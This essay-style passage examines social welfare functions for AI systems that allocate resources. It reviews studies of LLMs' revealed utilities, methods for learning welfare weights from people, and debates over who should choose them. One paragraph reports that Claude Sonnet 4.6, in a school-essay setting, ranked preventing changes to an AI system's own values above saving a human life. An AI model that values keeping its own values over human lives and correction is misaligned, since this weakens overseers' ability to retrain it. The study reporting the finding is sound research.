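The size of such ratios is sensitive to the difference between the two countries, because the formula puts that difference in the exponent. Halving it reduces a ratio of 10 to about 3. The formula also uses a logarithm, so saving two people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. The fitted function therefore does not simply add up lives with a weight for each nationality.

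Mazeika and colleagues had reasons to take the utilities seriously. Larger models made more coherent choices and had more similar utilities. The largest models also gave the answer with the highest fitted utility to more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an informal rerun with newer models by the blogger Arctotherium, found large differences by race and sex in every model tested except Grok 4 Fast.

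All these results depend on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o compared the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" for every pair of countries.

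This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a deep-seated bias against Americans, but it doesn't establish that the model would allocate impartially. A hospital with one dose left has to choose a patient and can't answer with the midpoint of a scale. The forced choices may show how the model breaks ties, and a slight tendency there could add up to a large inequality over thousands of decisions. To find out, someone would have to test the model on allocating the dose, with the option to toss a coin if the hospital would allow it.

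### The same model in different tasks

The most direct way to test whether a model's choices are stable is to ask it the same question during different kinds of work. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices models made in a neutral prompt with those they made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama models on 50 outcomes, including nuclear war, sums of money and averting a death in each of seven regions.

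The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings. The average correlation between the rankings in any two settings was 0.96, so a model that preferred saving a life to receiving money in one setting generally did so in the others. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another, and these were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. For human life against money, the median was about 1.9 times. Some pairs shifted by a factor of more than 20, but a ratio can change a lot when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, so I put more weight on the medians.

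For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's own values above preventing one death when the setting was a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues cannot tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to read, but the people affected receive the same allocation either way.

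Some evidence suggests that models' choices are stable, at least when only the wording changes. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that decisions guided by general values barely changed when the prompt was reworded, and that ten models gave very similar answers to a values questionnaire in English and Chinese. Giving a model a different task is a much larger change than rewording a question. When Trhlik and colleagues tested a Llama model's preferences between countries, paraphrasing produced significant differences in 10 per cent of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37 per cent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cautiously estimates a model's inequality aversion separately for each of three games, instead of assuming that one number fits all of them.

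Together, the studies suggest that a language model has some tendencies that persist across prompts, such as ranking lives above money, but does not follow a single social welfare function across them. Its choices within one task and one prompt may be regular enough to fit a function to, but a different prompt can change the fitted weights enough to reverse a decision. In the earlier choice between utilities of (10, 10) and (25, 1), for example, a model that acts as if its inequality aversion e were 0.25 would choose (25, 1). If a new task multiplied the worse-off person's relative weight by 2.47, the same shift as for Trhlik and colleagues' median pair, e would rise to about 0.53 and the model would choose (10, 10).

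A model's allocations can change even when the prompt does not. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that, in experiments on sharing between AI agents, a commercial model's rate of giving to a partner it knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, while the model's name stayed the same. Some effects kept the same direction; for example, an unfavourable report about a partner still reduced giving. An operator relying on a test from the week before would have predicted that effect correctly but underestimated how much the model gave.

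## Can the function be learned from the people it affects?

A developer could try to learn a social welfare function from people instead of writing it alone or leaving it to a language model's tendencies. Past decisions by someone in charge, answers to questions about distribution, and votes can each reveal something about how people weigh gains against losses. But the developer still has to decide whom to learn from and what to do when those people disagree.

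### Fitting a function to past decisions

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health officials made thousands of decisions about closing schools, restaurants and gyms. Closing a school helped medically vulnerable people but cost pupils and parents a good deal. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask which function would explain decisions like these. They assume that the decision maker ranks options by a weighted power mean,

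M = (w1 × u1^p + ... + wn × un^p)^(1/p),

where the weights w add up to one. With equal weights, this is the same family as before, with p = 1 − e, but it also allows p above 1, which describes someone who prefers inequality. A program then searches for the p, and if necessary the weights, that best fit the record.

Suppose an official who gives everyone equal weight chooses utilities of (10, 10) over (25, 1). Her e must then be above about 0.38. If she also chooses (30, 4) over (10, 10), her e must be below about 1.18. Each further choice can narrow the range.

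Pardeshi and colleagues prove limits on how many such choices the program needs. If it is given the weights, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of people affected, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. If the program must also learn everyone's weight, the same increase in people multiplies the number by about 2,000. The program needs about 1.6 times as many choices if a known 10 per cent of those in the record are wrong at random, and 25 times as many if 40 per cent are.

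Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations valued each possible destination, using features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues then chose a p and a set of weights themselves, generated the judgements these would produce, added noise, and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. The estimated weights came closer to the true ones as the data grew and the noise fell. When p was −1.62, which means strong inequality aversion, the estimates of p from comparisons varied more. The test shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it did not recover any real decision maker's function.

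With real decisions, the units of utility would matter again. If an analyst records the second person's utility on a scale twenty times finer, the official's first choice becomes (10, 200) over (25, 20). With equal weights, that choice now implies that e is below about 1.7, whereas before it implied that e was above 0.38. If the program learned the weights, they would offset the change of units, but nobody could interpret them without first fixing the units.

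The program could also mistake the official's factual errors for her welfare weights, as with Grok 4's job assignments. Even if it fitted her choices perfectly, it would capture only her judgement, which the pupils and parents may not share.

### Asking people about distribution

Researchers can ask the people affected, as Cooper and colleagues did in Britain, or observe the choices they make in their own lives. Observation is cheaper, but it may reveal nothing about their views on distribution. *What is the general Welfare?*, by the economist Charles Manski, shows that people with strong views about equality behave exactly as selfish people do when their concern for others is separate from their own interests and their own actions barely affect the overall distribution. A mother who would vote for equal tutoring may still book every hour she can for her son, because leaving one free would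 not make the system noticeably fairer. A program that learned from her bookings would miss her view of how the school should share out the hours.

Manski also argues that people hold different distributional preferences and that economists have usually assumed otherwise. Some people want more equality, and others want to increase particular inequalities. Even people who say they favour equity may mean incompatible things. In one of his examples, a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another, so a health service cannot equalise both the rate of treatment and the rate of recovery. If there are 100 doses for two groups of 100 patients, and the treatment cures 80 per cent of those who get it in group A and 40 per cent in group B, giving each group 50 doses would cure 40 patients in A and 20 in B.

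| Aim | Doses for A | Doses for B | Cured in A | Cured in B | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Equal recovery | 33 | 67 | 26 | 27 | 53 |
| Most recoveries | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Asking people only whether the service should treat both groups equally would not distinguish supporters of the first plan from supporters of the second. A useful survey has to show people the numbers, which will often reveal that they disagree.

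### Learning from votes

If people disagree, they can vote. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in which researchers trained a program to find a way of sharing money that a majority would vote for.

Four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where everyone received 10. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. The researchers began with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns each player's contribution with its growth. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to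 the share of their own coins that they put in.

Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and the other three each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The rules also change how much people contribute. Under equal division, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 coins. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell from round to round under this rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

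Training a program on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues used earlier games to build simulated players that imitated human contributions and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most simulated votes. They tested that rule on new people, who played under it and a rival rule, then voted on which to play under again for money.

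| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on selfish, rational simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Human referees, paid for each vote they won | 62.4% of 244 people | 62% |

Koster and colleagues report 2,508 participants in the first three contests, although the votes add up to 3,260. The AI's rule had a small advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule, but this disappeared when starting amounts were most unequal, where the AI's rule won 47 per cent of the vote.

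The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The rule trained on rational players was less popular because it paid the three poorer players at the richer one's expense. The richer player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

These results are good evidence that a program can find a popular rule in a small game, but weaker evidence about what people think is fair, because Koster and colleagues modelled each vote on the player's own payout relative to their starting coins. This was the best predictor of votes in pilot studies, but using it also put welfare weights into the training. When starting amounts are 10 and 2, an extra coin raises the poorer player's relative payout by a half and the richer player's by a tenth. If both are undecided between two rules, giving the coin to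 the poorer player therefore adds five times as many expected votes. Giving it to someone already almost certain to vote for the AI's rule adds hardly any. With the settings Koster and colleagues used, a player whose relative payout is already 3 points higher under the AI's rule responds to a further increase about a seventeenth as much as an undecided player.

Koster and colleagues write that their approach spares AI researchers the burden of choosing an objective for each domain. But they chose the majority principle, which can favour most people at a minority's expense. They acknowledge this danger and consider it less acute in their game because the poorer players outnumber the richer one, but that reasoning does not apply where the people who need protection are a minority.

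In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the same researchers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) accept that someone must choose which groups to sample and how to combine their preferences. They also describe a later method for the game that needs no rival rules from philosophy. It starts with a random rule, has people play under two versions of it, and trains a new rule to win more votes from simulated copies of those people. After about seven rounds, the result was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. This removes the researchers' ideas about good rules from the training, but the program still learns from votes. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know this might behave strategically to influence the final rule. They also call this kind of voting a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation and institutions.

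### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Another group at DeepMind tried to keep self-interest out of the answers. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game about harvesting trees. Each participant played with an AI assistant and three other players, who were in fact computer programs. Some positions had many trees and others few. Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant, either to help the worst-off players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning their position, while those in the comparison group already knew theirs.

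Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 people and kept 2,101 after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions or otherwise did not qualify. They report the effect as an odds ratio, where the odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't. If 50 per cent of people supported a principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise that to 72 per cent.

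| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide. The last result suggests that the wording matters. When participants saw only charts of the outcomes, without a sentence about helping the disadvantaged, the veil made no reliable difference to their choices.

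The researchers then gave everyone a new position and asked what they would choose in another round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. The results give some support to Rawls's prediction that people who chose to help the worst-off from behind the veil would still accept that choice once they knew their position. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so nobody lost anything by keeping their principle.

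Participants' explanations seem to contradict the view that the veil only makes people cautious, but they don't establish that thinking about fairness caused people's choices. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by the researchers' measure, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and their political orientation for less than 3 per cent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just voted to help the worst-off is likely to call that fair.

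The choices also don't show how much total harvest people would give up to help the worst-off. With only two options, the experiment can place someone's inequality aversion above or below one threshold, but it can't estimate e. Participants could not choose a mixed principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, although earlier experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite found support for it.

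The two DeepMind experiments differed in what people knew when they were asked. Koster and colleagues' players knew their position and had played under both rules, while Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil knew neither their position nor how the round would turn out. A developer who used both methods on the same people could get two different answers, and would then have to decide which to build into the system.

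### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

| Study | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pardeshi and colleagues | 18 people involved in food donations | Utilities estimated from comparisons | A power mean |
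| Koster and colleagues | Online workers in Britain and the United States | Votes after playing under two rules | The number of votes |
| Weidinger and colleagues | People recruited online | A choice between two principles | The share choosing each |

The choice of whose views count, known as standing, can decide the result before anyone gives an opinion. In the food example, the people who eat the donations have no utility function of their own, so the organisations that feed them have to stand in for them. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go. Passengers gain from speed, while everyone else bears the pollution, and one study he cites found that driving style alone changed such a car's energy use per mile by up to 13 per cent. Children, future generations and animals are harder cases, because someone else would have to speak for them.

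Preferences are difficult to measure because different methods can give different answers for the same person. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to prefer speed if the car learns from her driving, but efficiency if it asks her. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated annual rates ran from −6 per cent, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Much of this variation seems to come from the methods used.

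One response is to ask what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on roughly this, which he called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Baum replies that the designer would still have to decide whether people do this thinking alone or together, when they stop, and how to handle any remaining contradictions. More reflection also may not improve every view. For example, the philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the conclusion that people should stop having children, which most people would not consider an improvement.

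Aggregating people's views raises the problems of voting and of comparing how strongly people hold those views. A system can also aggregate views by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so the most persistent users had the most influence and taught it to be obscene.

A designer cannot escape these decisions by telling the system to consult people about them, because the designer must still specify whom to consult and how. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to grant it. He concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out" and that consulting society can at most reduce how much they impose their own views. That reduction may still be worth having, since a developer who chooses a fair sample and a voting rule has less control over who gets the tutoring than one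 who chooses the hours.

### A rule for choosing the rule

If people favour different social welfare functions, combining those functions requires another rule, and people may disagree about that rule too. An earlier draft of *What is the general Welfare?* points out that individuals can have preferences about how society combines their preferences.

Suppose a school asks 100 parents how to divide its 100 hours of tutoring between pupils A and B. Of these parents, 45 support maximising the sum, which gives A 80 hours, 15 support maximising the Nash product, which gives A 50, and 40 support maximin, which gives A 20.

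| How the school combines the answers | Hours for A |
|---|---|
| Use the function with the most supporters | 80 |
| Take the median of the preferred hours | 50 |
| Average the preferred hours | 51.5 |
| Average the preferred values of e | 20 |

The last rule gives A 20 hours because maximin corresponds to an infinite e, so even one supporter makes the average infinite. The school could hold a vote on which of the four rules to use. But if the parents judge each rule by its result, 45 will choose the first, 15 the second and 40 the last. This is the same split as before, and a further vote on how to count that vote could split the same way.

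The disagreement can sometimes shrink. If every parent favoured a split that gave A between 45 and 55 hours, all four rules would give a result in that range, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. So disputes matter less at higher levels only when people's views are close together. Surveys can show how close those views are for a given system.

Parents might also agree on a rule if they had to choose it before knowing which decisions it would settle. A parent who expects to win some votes and lose others has a reason to accept majority rule, even if she dislikes one of the results. Legislatures work in a similar way, without first proving that their voting rule is the best one. So in practice the regress can end in a procedure that people accept.

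Like Hicks's defence of the compensation test, this answer assumes that the losers change from one decision to the next. If B's parents belong to a group that loses every vote about tutoring, they have little reason to accept the procedure. The agreement also includes only the people who were asked. Men who agreed among themselves on majority rule, for example, had not settled whether women should vote.

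### Popular rules and just rules

A procedure can produce an unjust result even if everyone accepts it. Suppose nine of a town's ten residents dislike the tenth, and each would gain 1 unit of utility from seeing a clinic turn him away. Treatment is worth 5 units to him. A system that learned all ten residents' preferences and maximised total utility would refuse to treat him, because the others' combined gain of 9 units is larger than his loss of 5. The residents would also refuse him treatment if they decided by majority vote.

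Economists often avoid this result by counting only how each person's own life goes. *What is the general Welfare?* quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who explains that otherwise the allocation would depend on the "contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings". But this restriction excludes the views about fairness that Koster, Weidinger and their colleagues hoped to learn from. In a review that Manski cites, the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness argue that such views should be included because economics claims to respect people's preferences.

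A developer could count concern for others and ignore hostility, but would have to tell them apart. Someone who wants the clinic to turn away patients who missed earlier appointments may dislike those patients, or may think the rule is fair to everyone else. A veil of ignorance offers a partial test, since a resident who might be the tenth has a reason to oppose a rule that excludes him. He might still gamble on the rule, because with an equal chance of being any of the ten, and counting the hostility, he would expect 0.9 units from refusal and 0.5 from treatment.

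Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the program's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected majorities. In the clinic example, a right to treatment would be enough to save the tenth resident, because someone had decided in advance that the other nine could not vote to remove it.

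## Who should decide?

In the clinic example, a right to treatment protects the tenth resident only if somebody had the authority to grant it and his neighbours cannot vote it away. Before a vote, survey or formula can be used, someone must decide who may choose. The candidates are the companies that build AI systems, their users, economists and other experts, elected governments, citizen panels, a market of competing systems, and the AI system itself.

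Different people can choose the social welfare function, apply it to particular cases, and hear any challenges to the results. For example, a health ministry could decide how much priority the sickest patients get, a hospital's allocator could rank the patients, and an independent tribunal could hear their complaints.

### Developers and owners

Developers know how their systems work and can change a harmful objective faster than a legislature could. Korinek and Balwit accept that a perfectly altruistic operator who implemented society's preferences would solve the problem of social alignment, but they warn that an altruist who misreads society becomes a dictator. The warning also applies to an operator who read society correctly at first, because if people's views change and the system's objective does not, the operator is imposing an outdated judgement. Korinek and Balwit consider this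 a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the operator.

Two leading developers publish the rules they set for their models. OpenAI's are in a document called the Model Spec. The first change McKay lists in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* is a "chain of command" for instructions, in which OpenAI's own rules have priority over instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses have priority over users. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making process has the final say. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it is wiser than anyone else.

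Both companies therefore keep the last word on their models' values, but neither document contains a social welfare function. Anthropic lists values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including equality, the protection of vulnerable groups and individual autonomy. Where ethical traditions conflict, Anthropic asks Claude to emphasise cooperation and terms that many different people could accept. On divisive political questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information and be reticent about its own opinions.

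OpenAI also asks for objectivity on contested topics, and its fairness rule is to treat similar cases alike, which economists call horizontal equity. This rule helps little with pupils A and B, who differ in how much they gain from an hour of tutoring. Since 2025, OpenAI has told its models to consider its goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to act on that goal directly unless someone instructs them to.

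This restraint makes sense for a chatbot that answers questions about taxes. But if a school uses the same model to allocate hours and the head teacher types "divide the hours fairly", neither company's rules determine whether A gets 80 hours, 50 or 20. The developer has decided whose instructions count, but the distributional judgement still depends on the head teacher's wording and the model's tendencies.

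Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, doubts that voluntary company ethics can fill such gaps. He argues that if firms mainly maximise profit, their ethics will either be cosmetic or serve a commercial purpose, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad press.

Even a common test of fairness can reflect the owner's aims. "Predictive parity" requires that the people selected from each group do equally well, on average, on the outcome the decision maker cares about. Suppose a lender can predict perfectly who will repay. In one group 80 per cent would repay, and in another only 40 per cent. If the lender lends to exactly those people, every borrower in both groups repays, so it passes the test and also maximises its profit. Members of the second group are half as likely to get a loan, and the test does not measure how much a loan would have been worth to the people refused.

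Kasy agrees that outside pressure can bring profit closer to social welfare. Workers could apply it through strikes, journalists and campaigners through publicity and boycotts, and governments through taxes, laws and the courts. A defender of developers can cite this pressure, but anyone who relies on it no longer holds that developers should decide alone.

### Individual users

Users usually know their own aims better than a company does. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people customise its models. A robot's owner can decide alone how to trade speed against energy use.

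A user whose choice affects other people is a party to the dispute. One child's mother can tell an AI assistant to book every hour of tutoring it can find, and another child's father can do the same. Both assistants do what their users want, and the hours go to the family with the faster assistant.

Some people propose giving individuals property rights over their data, but Kasy considers this inadequate. The loan example suggests one reason. A lender can refuse Bob because of patterns in thousands of other people's records, so Bob gains little by withholding his own.

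Users can still decide a great deal within limits that someone else has set. Korinek and Balwit point out that people who disagree about outcomes may agree to leave a choice free, as most societies do when they let companies compete within the law. The school could give each pupil a fixed number of hours and let families choose the times.

### Economists and other experts

The case for experts depends on a division of labour. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes welfare economics as using values to define social welfare and science to establish what is known about a policy's consequences. An economist could then estimate how much each pupil gains from an hour, and society would choose the degree of inequality aversion. A Kenan Institute article makes the same distinction for taxes, saying that economists have "no professional opinion" about what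 would be just.

Manski doubts that fellow economists always respect this division. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) lists "conflating science and advocacy" among the practices that make policy analysis less credible. In the June 2025 version of *What is the general Welfare?*, he applied the charge to social welfare functions, writing that economists "sometimes use a veneer of pragmatism" and may deliberately specify functions that justify the policies they favour. The October 2025 version drops that accusation but keeps a milder concern, that economists commonly study functions far removed from what the population prefers. The milder claim is easier to defend because it needs no evidence about motives.

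Manski's discussion of climate policy shows how much experts can decide through a single number. Economists compare present costs with future damage by applying a discount rate, which reduces the value of a gain or loss for each year until it happens. A loss of 1,000 dollars a century from now counts as about 370 dollars today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but only about 20 dollars at 4 per cent. In 2007, Nicholas Stern used a relatively low rate and concluded that governments should cut emissions quickly and aggressively, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slower, more moderate cuts. The rate partly expresses a judgement about how much future generations should count. Researchers can't ask people who are not yet born for their judgement, but they could ask people alive today. Manski notes that researchers normally choose the rate themselves.

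Experts can avoid making the choice for everyone by calculating the best policy under several different assumptions about what people value, as Manski recommends. The calculation can surprise the people whose values it uses. Suppose a school has an AI tutor that can serve only some of its pupils, and each pupil who gets access gains 1 unit of utility. People also dislike unequal access. If a fraction f of the pupils get it, average welfare changes by

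f − 2f(1 − f),

where the second term is the cost of inequality, which disappears if everyone or nobody has access. If the school can serve 40 per cent of its pupils, doing so lowers average welfare by 0.08, so the best policy is to serve nobody. If it can serve 60 per cent, doing so raises average welfare by 0.12. This is a simple version of a model in Manski's paper, in which the best policy can also jump from no access to as much as possible. Someone who claimed to dislike inequality this much might reconsider after seeing that it means switching off the tutor.

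Manski suggests finding out how much people care by asking random samples of the population to predict what they would choose in detailed hypothetical situations. The economist running the survey still chooses the situations, but other researchers can check whether other situations produce different answers.

### Elected governments

An elected government can bind every developer in its territory, and voters who dislike its rules can replace the people who made them. Some governments have published explicit welfare weights, usually for monetary gains and losses, so there is a record of the results.

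Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to US federal agencies on how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version called for a separate description of who would gain and lose, while the usual totals counted every dollar equally. In November 2023, under President Biden, the office revised the circular to let agencies give more weight to dollars that go to poorer people. The office estimated that the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

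In the earlier example, someone with an income of 100,000 dollars gains 120 dollars and someone with an income of 10,000 loses 100. The change passes under the 2003 method but fails under the 2023 weights, which count a dollar about 25 times as much for the poorer person. An AI system that took its weights from the circular could have reversed its recommendation twice within 15 months, although nothing about the two people had changed. Even the 2023 version corrected only for how much money matters to people at different incomes, which amounted to a plain sum of utilities with no added inequality aversion.

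In Britain, the Treasury's Green Book, which guides the appraisal of public spending, suggested weights in its 2003 edition, under a Labour government. These were based on the assumption that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The 2018 edition, under a Conservative government, kept the approach but made the weights steeper. If one person had ten times the income of another, a pound for the poorer person now counted about 20 times as much as a pound for the richer one, up from ten times. The American case supports the claim that weights change with those in power, but the British case suggests that an established method can survive a change of party.

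Voters may regard such changes as a strength, since people who elect a government with different views on inequality can reasonably expect policy to change. The danger is that official weights reflect influence more than votes. Kasy suggests that weights inferred from existing policies, such as those Hendren calculated from American taxes, measure "effective social power", meaning whose interests the government actually serves.

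Governments also answer only to their own citizens. The customer support workers in the earlier example could lose their jobs to an AI system in a country where they have no vote. And a government may have no social welfare function to give a developer. Manski writes that "No external social planner exists in a democracy", and that the political process need not maximise anything. A legislature can pass one law that gives a poor person's gain twice the weight of a rich person's and another that gives them equal weight, which leaves the developer with no single value of e to use.

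Legislatures are better at setting rights and limits, which a system can follow without a complete ranking. They can also decide who settles the remaining questions. Korinek and Balwit describe resolving such conflicts as a fundamental goal of governance.

### Panels of citizens

Elections decide many issues at once, so a vote for a party reveals little about how someone wants an AI system to behave. Several AI companies have asked members of the public directly.

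The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern and looked for statements that both groups supported.

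It did so by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller group support a statement, it has 78 per cent support overall and a score of 0.27. A statement that 60 per cent of each group supports has less support overall but a higher score, 0.36. Like the Nash product, this rule penalises leaving one side far behind.

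Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements and rewrote the successful ones as principles. They then trained one model on these public principles and another on the company's own, in each case by having a model judge and revise answers according to the principles. The two sets overlapped by about half, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group.

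But the method left out the statements that mattered most for distribution. One was that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both, so neither became a principle. Seeking consensus can produce a good list of shared values, but it doesn't help decide which of two pupils should get the hours they both want.

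Later projects involved more countries and more discussion. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. That year, Meta and Stanford University also brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants questioned experts and talked in small groups before giving their final views.

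In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from around the world. Participants judged answers to a set of prompts, and a version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI accepted some of the resulting proposals and rejected others. One change clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience.

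An average agreement of 80 per cent may not show who disagrees. Everyone might object to a fifth of the rankings, or a fifth of the people might object to all of them. The exercise also required participants to read English, which excluded most of the people such models may affect. The disagreements it found were about speech, so it offers little guidance for a system that allocates resources.

In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises, the company selected the participants, set the task and decided what to do with the answers, so the participants acted as advisers. A panel could have more authority if the company had to adopt its recommendations or publish reasons for refusing, or if a legislature had set it up.

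### Kasy's case for democratic control

Company panels give the people affected by an AI system only an advisory role. Kasy argues that those it affects in important ways should control what it maximises, because nearly every AI system creates winners and losers.

Kasy's practical reason is that a firm that must maximise profit cannot be relied on to choose technology that benefits people generally. His moral reason is that being able to determine one's own fate is valuable in itself, and people whose lives are closely connected can only do this together. He argues that most societies accept this principle in politics but abandon it at work, where the owners of capital decide.

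National elections would therefore not be enough. Kasy proposes public debate and binding decisions at many levels of society. Parents and pupils might control the objective of a school's timetable, and a legislature might control the objective of a tax system. These groups would also need control over data and computing power, which he calls the "means of prediction". Otherwise, a developer could accept the parents' objective and then train the system on data that made it impossible to achieve.

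Most people don't understand machine learning. Kasy accepts that they would need a basic grasp of it, but wants the debate to focus on what a system should maximise. That is more manageable, because a parent can have a sensible view on whether A should get 80, 50 or 20 hours without knowing how the software finds the answer.

Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Tutoring affects both pupils, the neighbour disturbed by the noise and the taxpayers who fund the school. Including only the families would ignore the neighbour's loss, but giving every taxpayer an equal vote would leave the pupils heavily outvoted. So although Kasy makes a strong case that owners should not have the last word, any particular assembly would need a separate justification. As in the clinic example, minorities would also need rights that a majority could not remove.

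### Many systems with different rules

Perhaps nobody needs to choose one social welfare function for everyone. If developers offered systems with different functions, people could pick the one they liked, and a bad choice would harm fewer people than it would if everyone used the same system. Competition would also show how different functions work in practice.

This works well for a club or a voluntary insurance scheme, but less well when the systems draw on the same resources. Suppose one school maximises the sum of its pupils' utilities, another uses maximin, and they share 100 hours of tutoring. Someone has to divide the hours between the schools before either can apply its rule.

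Baum (2024) observes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that markets also combine people's values, but usually give more weight to the values of the rich. Patients also can't compare hospitals' allocators in an emergency, and loan applicants don't choose the lender's software.

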